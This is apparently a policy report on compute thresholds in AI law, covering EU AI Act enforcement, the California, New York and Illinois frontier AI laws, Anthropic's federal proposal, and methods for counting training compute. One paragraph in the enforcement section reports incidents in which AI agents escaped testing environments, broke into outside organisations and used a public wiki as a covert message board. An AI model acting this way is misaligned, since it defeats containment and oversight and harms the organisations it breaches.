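National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office. The duties and the power to enforce them began on different dates:

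- **2 August 2025:** the duties in Chapter V began to apply to new models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

So for the first year, a developer could break the law without risking a fine from the Commission. The last date applies to GPT-4, released in 2023.

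Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's main powers by article:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through others, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

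The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For larger companies it is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act was $10,000.

The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, or for refusing access to a model. A developer that gave a false compute figure in reply to a formal request would risk a fine for the answer alone, if the Commission could show it was false.

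The Commission is likely to escalate slowly. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first request risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission issues a second. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

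The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed a systemic risk, and to have prepared their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article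 55, so the Office must have some working view of which providers belong in that category.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

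Several incidents soon tested the safety rules. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

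On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's account of that report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for further details, including how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission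 also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The outcome of these cases may depend on an exemption in the Act that is unrelated to compute. It covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent loose in another company's systems was operating in such conditions.

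Another argument is that the Act can cover models a company uses only internally. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explained that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore cover an unreleased model if its developer already relies on it for everyday work. The argument is weaker for a model that is still only being tested, and no court has settled the question.

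As far as public sources show, by early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any developer, ordered measures under Article 93, designated any model below the threshold or published a list of models with systemic risk. No developer was publicly known to have notified it of crossing 10^25. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, held its second regular meeting on 23 November.

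Four months is too short to call this a failure to enforce. But as far as is known, the Commission has asked about security, outside evaluation, copyright and incidents, and has not challenged any developer's count of operations, so the threshold itself remains untested. In November, three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the compute figures.

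## How did US states and Congress reuse the thresholds?

California's legislature adopted Biden's figure of 10^26 operations while his executive order was still in force, and three states have since written it into law. Trump's revocation of the order did not affect those laws, because the states passed them under their own powers.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts, but not the cost thresholds.

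The cost test would have kept start-ups out, but because both conditions had to hold, it would also have raised the real threshold as computation got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's minimum price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. If a dollar bought twice as much computation two years later, the developer would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26.

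SB 1047 went further than Biden's order. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, for up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also contained a know-your-customer rule for operators of large computing clusters, which it defined by the same speeds as Biden's order.

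Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where a model was used and would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial.

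Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, as the MegaSyn case had already shown. But that is a reason to add rules for small models rather than leave large ones unregulated. His second objection is stronger for harms like biased hiring, which depend on how a company uses a model. It matters less for a thief who steals the weights or a user who wants help with a weapon, since both would ignore the developer's intended use.

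### Three state laws with the same threshold

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26. His objection about small models applies equally to SB 53. The main change was in developers' duties. SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose information, a lighter duty that better suits a crude threshold. It does not forbid them to release a risky model or require them to be able to shut one down.

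Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, notes that California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. This closes a gap in the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, which applied to single training runs.

SB 53 has two tiers. The first requires any developer of a frontier model to publish basic facts about each new model when releasing it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The second tier applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Such a company must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these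 as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that crossed 10^26 would have duties but couldn't be fined for violating them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

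Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows that all three laws use the same revenue test.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
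| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for a large developer | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Exemption for university research | No | Yes | No |

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the amended law uses California's revenue test instead. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.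 A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's legislature had also wanted outside audits. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), that provision was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence. Illinois then adopted it. Large developers there will have to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, as in California, and pay independent auditors to check each year that they follow them. Only the disclosures to the state and the protections for whistleblowers start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the audits will come later.

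GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as a set that looks deliberately coordinated. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar ones, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A shared definition lets companies do one calculation for every state, but if 10^26 is the wrong threshold, every state that uses it will have the same problem.

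As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three in force. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) review the law a year after it passed and see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies get some power to check. They write that several hypothetical risks became documented ones over that year, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases.

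In the report, Singer and colleagues say less about whether the law covers the right companies. They list that among the choices California still has to make, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state needs better outside evaluation and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Changing the threshold would take a new statute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but it can't make them, whereas the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself.

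### The federal dispute over 10^25

By December 2026 Congress had not enacted a threshold for frontier models. The proposal that caused the most argument about where to put one came from a company that it would regulate. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal law that would cover a developer only if it met two conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
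- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that the combined test would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. That list may be too short, since Amazon and Microsoft are also rich and train their own models. But it still has far fewer companies than a test based on compute alone would cover. Rijo cites Epoch AI's count of 12 developers with publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025.

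Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump White House on AI, criticized the threshold the next day. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces the start of his post, he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed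 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks estimated 10^25 to be about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models. He argued that the rules would protect the leading companies because rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* covers an earlier round of this quarrel, in October 2025, when Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had by then endorsed SB 53, praising its exemptions for smaller companies.

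Amodei answered the general charge in August 2026, two months before the leak. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending.

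If the bill keeps the framework's second condition, it should protect today's start-ups. A well-funded young company can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but it would remain exempt until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research.

Sacks's objection is harder to dismiss because of the word "eventually". As computation gets cheaper, an ordinary software company may be able to train a model above 10^25 for its own products. If most of those products contain some AI, much of the company's revenue could count as AI revenue, and an established, medium-sized firm would meet both conditions while far from the frontier. This would take some years, and the yearly review could prevent it if the agency had the power to raise the thresholds.

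Sacks's comparison with leading models is also weaker than it sounds. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 or higher would not cover those models.

Most of the other criticism came from people who thought the bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's judgement.

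Both bills would also override the state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's version would replace three laws that have a threshold of 10^26 with a federal law that starts at 10^25. It would cover more models, but Hashim argues that the states would lose the power to regulate them more strictly. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". In his response, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he promised to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

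### What a test of company size repairs

As chips improve, a fixed compute threshold reaches smaller and smaller firms. Adding a money test solves this problem and also lets lawmakers set the compute threshold lower. A threshold of 10^25 covers efficient models that 10^26 would miss, while the money test exempts most small developers.

A revenue test exempts a company that has investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Under the state laws, such a company could train a frontier model and avoid the duties and fines for large developers. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover such a company if it spent the money fast enough. The state laws also use the preceding year's revenue, so a company that grows quickly can stay in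 the lower tier for months after it has become large.

The states use total revenue, which is easy to find in a company's accounts, and counting affiliates stops a large group from hiding its AI work in a small subsidiary. AI revenue is a fairer measure of a company's place in the industry but much harder to calculate. Google, for instance, would have to decide how much of its search advertising revenue comes from AI.

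No money test covers a dangerous model from a small developer. Lawmakers have in effect accepted that risk to spare start-ups, although a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. A rich company whose model is efficient enough to stay under the compute threshold is also exempt if the law requires both conditions.

A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposes making the developer, not the model, the main trigger for regulation. For example, a rule could cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. A rich company could not then avoid the rule by training a model with slightly fewer operations. How the company classified its spending would still matter, but financial auditors already examine that sort of question.

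The laws that states have passed keep the compute threshold and add the revenue test. Auditors routinely check revenue, but the compute figure still comes from the developer. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its safety framework, not whether it counted its operations correctly. A company with billions in revenue could therefore escape the laws by reporting a total just below 10^26 operations.

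## How is a model's training compute counted?

Even an honest developer can only estimate its training compute. Thousands of chips perform the operations over weeks or months, and the developer estimates the total either afterwards or in advance from its plans. No standard method exists, as Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 and Erben and colleagues repeated in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. Both works draw on the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, whose guidance is the nearest thing to a standard.

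The arithmetic for a model's training compute is fairly easy, but agreeing on which computation to include is much harder. That choice can put a model above or below a legal threshold.

### Two formulas

The parameter method starts from the model's design and its training data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a word or part of a word. If the model trains on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

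The 6 in the formula comes from the two parts of a training step. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text but is usually small.

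The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieved. U is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. For language models, Erben and colleagues put U between 20% and 60%.

The chip's speed, H, depends on the number format. A chip typically performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that uses the speed for the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, whatever the format.

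Erben and colleagues mainly favour the hardware method for regulation. It is simple, it works for any training technique, and a developer can use it without revealing the model's design or the size of its dataset. But it gives only one total for everything the chips did. If a rule excludes some kinds of work, the developer needs the parameter method to separate them, or has to run the excluded work on different chips. The hardware method also doesn't count work done on another company's machines, such as generating answers that the developer buys from a rival's model.

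### One model, counted both ways

Meta published unusually full figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes a standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the technical summary *Llama 3.1*. The parameter method gives:

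6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware method, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is about 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That figure stands for N · L. An H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format Meta used is 989 trillion operations a second, and Meta reported achieving 38% to 43% of the peak. At 40%, the result is:

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

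| Method | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Parameters, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameters, allowing for long texts | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at 38% of peak | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at 40% of peak | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at 43% of peak | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at an assumed 50% of peak | 5.5 × 10^25 |

At 40% of peak, the hardware estimate is about 16% higher than the simple parameter estimate. Part of the gap comes from work the simple formula leaves out. Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the longer texts in Meta's data. The rest may come from rounding, or from chip-hours used for something other than processing those 15.6 trillion tokens.

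The last row is for cases where hardware utilization has to be guessed. It uses 50%, which the Commission assumed in its own worked examples for smaller models. This makes the hardware estimate for Llama 45% higher than the parameter estimate.

The two methods are also not fully independent. Developers often calculate U by comparing the number of tokens their chips process each second with the number the chips could process at full speed, given the model's design. That calculation uses the parameter count, so a mistake in the count would affect both estimates. Developers can instead measure how busy the chips were, but that would include work the Commission lets them leave out, such as recalculating intermediate results that some developers discard to save memory.

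The estimates for Llama agree more closely than most. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier research that found differences of up to a factor of two. Such differences don't affect Llama's legal position, because every figure in the table is well above 10^25 and well below 10^26, but they could determine whether a model near a threshold is counted as above or below it.

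Suppose one method gives 7.2 × 10^24 and the other 1.44 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use their average to decide whether the model crosses the threshold. But the main text of their study recommends the geometric mean, which here is 1.02 × 10^25 and above the threshold, while the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is 9.6 × 10^24 and below it. The inconsistency is probably an oversight, but it shows that whether a rule applies to a model can depend on a detail few legislators would think to specify.

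The Commission lets developers choose their own method instead of adopting an average, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error.

Heim and Koessler don't think the exact counting method is critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference in the count equals six months' growth. This reasoning works for identifying the largest current models, but it is less helpful to a company that needs to know which duties apply to a model close to the threshold.

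### What belongs in the total

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so leaving out the rest made little difference to the count. Since then, developers have relied much more on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, all of which can use a lot of compute.

Under Recital 111, the Act's "cumulative" compute covers all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

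Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws that justify a compute threshold describe pre-training, and that developers fine-tune models too often for it to be practical to measure compute again each time. They also found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. However, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek later spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. A rule that counted only pre-training would give developers a reason to move more work into the later stages.

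Counting post-training compute doesn't make the total a much better measure of capability, though. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Adding 1% or even 20% to the total reflects only a small part of such a gain.

Erben and colleagues propose two questions for deciding what to count:

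- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. To limit paperwork, developers would not have to track small items in detail if together they came to less than 20% of the total.

The Commission's rule is broader. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from exceptions listed in the guidelines. The difference matters most for synthetic data.

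### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data are training examples that another model has generated. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train a model on these examples but not the compute used to generate them. They compare generating the examples to preparing any other dataset, since a developer can store the results and use them to train many models. They also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

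The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including examples the developer discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those ten.

A hypothetical model shows the effect. It has 100 billion parameters and trains on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The developer got them by having another model of the same size write ten trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all ten trillion took about 2 × 10^24 operations.

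| Rule for synthetic data | Total |
|---|---|
| Leave out the writing (Erben and colleagues) | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Count the writing of the tokens kept | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Count the writing of all the tokens (Commission) | 1.04 × 10^25 |

Only the Commission's rule puts the model above 10^25. On a literal reading, the developer could get back below the threshold by publishing the dataset. The Commission made the exception for public data because it may be impossible to tell synthetic text from other public text.

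The Commission's rule fits the Act better, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because Recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation. But the rule is harder to follow, because a company that buys a private dataset may not know how much compute went into it. Even for a public dataset, the total can be impossible to calculate. Seventeen models wrote the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, and the owners of many of those models have not disclosed how much compute they used.

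In reinforcement learning, generating data and learning from it can be hard to separate, because the model produces its own training examples as it trains. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of these operations.

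Erben and colleagues would count both parts, because the moves depended on how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful to a different program. The Commission's general rule leads to the same result. The distinction is less clear for language models. DeepSeek used R1 to improve another model, so outputs from a model trained this way can be useful to other models. Erben and colleagues say they know little about how developers carry out this stage of training, because most companies don't publish the details.

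Reinforcement learning often uses a separate "reward model" to score answers. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the reward model. Erben and colleagues would also leave out this compute if the reward model stays fixed, but they would count the compute used to produce scores specific to the model being trained.

### Distilled, sparse and merged models

When a "student" model learns by distillation from a stronger "teacher", the Commission's annex on counting excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If training took 3 × 10^25 operations for the teacher and 5 × 10^24 for the student, the student would stay below the threshold unless generating the teacher's answers took a great deal of compute. Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training, but count the compute it uses while guiding the student.

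Another part of the guidelines supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. If the same company developed both models and the student counts as a later stage of the teacher, the teacher's 3 × 10^25 operations would count toward the student's total. The Commission has not explained how to reconcile the two passages.

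Mixture-of-experts models raise a simpler problem. They contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, so most parameters are idle at any moment. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. The Commission's version of the 6 · P · D formula uses the total number, but the Commission offers it only for certain dense models and otherwise asks for a count of the operations performed. A developer that used the total for a mixture-of-experts model could greatly overstate its compute. If a model has 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct figure is 3.6 × 10^24 operations, but counting all the parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25.

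Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. Averaging several saved copies from one training run adds almost nothing to the count, since each copy builds on the one before. If the models share a base but were trained further in different ways, Erben and colleagues would count the base's compute once and add the compute used to further train each model.

Erben and colleagues make an exception when a developer combines existing models into a new mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the model that took the most compute, reasoning that combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. The Commission tells developers to include the compute behind all the weights they combine. For ten models trained separately with 2 × 10^24 operations each, the count before any further training is 2 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' rule and 2 × 10^25 under the Commission's.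 Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute. They had seen no evidence of anyone doing so, and would revisit the rule if it happened.

### Abandoned runs, updates and other companies' changes

Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and some fail. Neither the study nor the Commission counts them. The Commission reasons that an experiment that only teaches the researchers something doesn't add to the model directly. The Commission also leaves out safety tests and other evaluations. An abandoned run does count if the developer later uses its weights as the starting point for the final model.

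Updates are harder to count. Companies now revise their models frequently, and Erben and colleagues leave open when a revised model becomes a new one. The Commission treats it as the same model as long as the same developer makes the changes, so the compute for each update is added to the total. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 operations and receives four updates of 6 × 10^23 each ends at 1.04 × 10^25, although no single update was large. This is a sensible way to stop a developer from dividing its training into small pieces, but it fits poorly with Recital 111, which refers to work done before deployment.

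If a different company does the further training, the Commission applies its one-third test. The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would have treated two companies differently for training models of different sizes on the same amount of new data.

However, the test leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total, but nobody appears to have a duty to report it. The first company's own total is below the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so it normally doesn't become the model's provider. Erben and colleagues would require notice once the original training and the additions together were reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

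### When does a developer know the total?

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25. That makes the date of a legal duty depend on what a company knew, and its knowledge builds up gradually. Erben and colleagues divide the process into six points:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The most it could use |
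| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | A rough size for the model and its dataset |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A better estimate, though plans may change |
| Committing chips to the run | Days to 2 weeks before | A confident estimate |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first real measurements |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | The final figure |

Early notice gives regulators time to prepare, but the plans may change or the run may never happen. Notice at the end of training is accurate but comes too late for any precautions during the run. Erben and colleagues choose the moment when the developer commits its chips, because by then it has a reliable estimate but hasn't yet spent most of the money.

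Even this moment is hard to date. The table lists it as a few days to two weeks before training. Elsewhere in the study, the experts say developers typically know one to three weeks ahead, and that the final decision on chips comes three to four weeks ahead. They had to infer all these timings from limited public information, because companies rarely describe their planning.

The Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute for as long as the model exists.

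All this assumes a large training run with a clear beginning. Some developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep training the same model instead of doing one large run. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they adopt a training plan they expect to cross the threshold within a set period, but don't say how long that period should be. If it is short, or the developer underestimates how much training it will do, the model could pass 10^25 during a routine update, after people have been using it for months.

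## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Even a perfectly accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute are usually more capable. This was true in 2023, but developers have since found ways to get the same ability from less compute. They also do more reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer, and train small models on the outputs of large ones. A single model may combine all of these methods, but they weaken a compute threshold in different ways, and a fix for one may not work for another.

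### The same ability from less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. Measuring it requires comparing models from different years, which is difficult because most tests are useful for only a short period. Models from before that period score near zero, and later ones score near 100%.

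Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(a · (K − D))

In the formula, K is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores. Many models had taken several of the same tests, and these overlaps let the researchers compare even models that had no test in common. Researchers can use such a scale to compare how much training compute it took to reach the same capability in different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount falls about sixfold a year.

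Suppose a model would have needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. Three years later, at that rate, it would need

10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost would fall from $70 million to roughly $320,000.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and other researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain a year. The newer estimate is based on tests of finished models, some of which reason at length before answering, so it may combine gains from better pre-training with gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute.

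A small experiment points to a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

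| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| The 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 |

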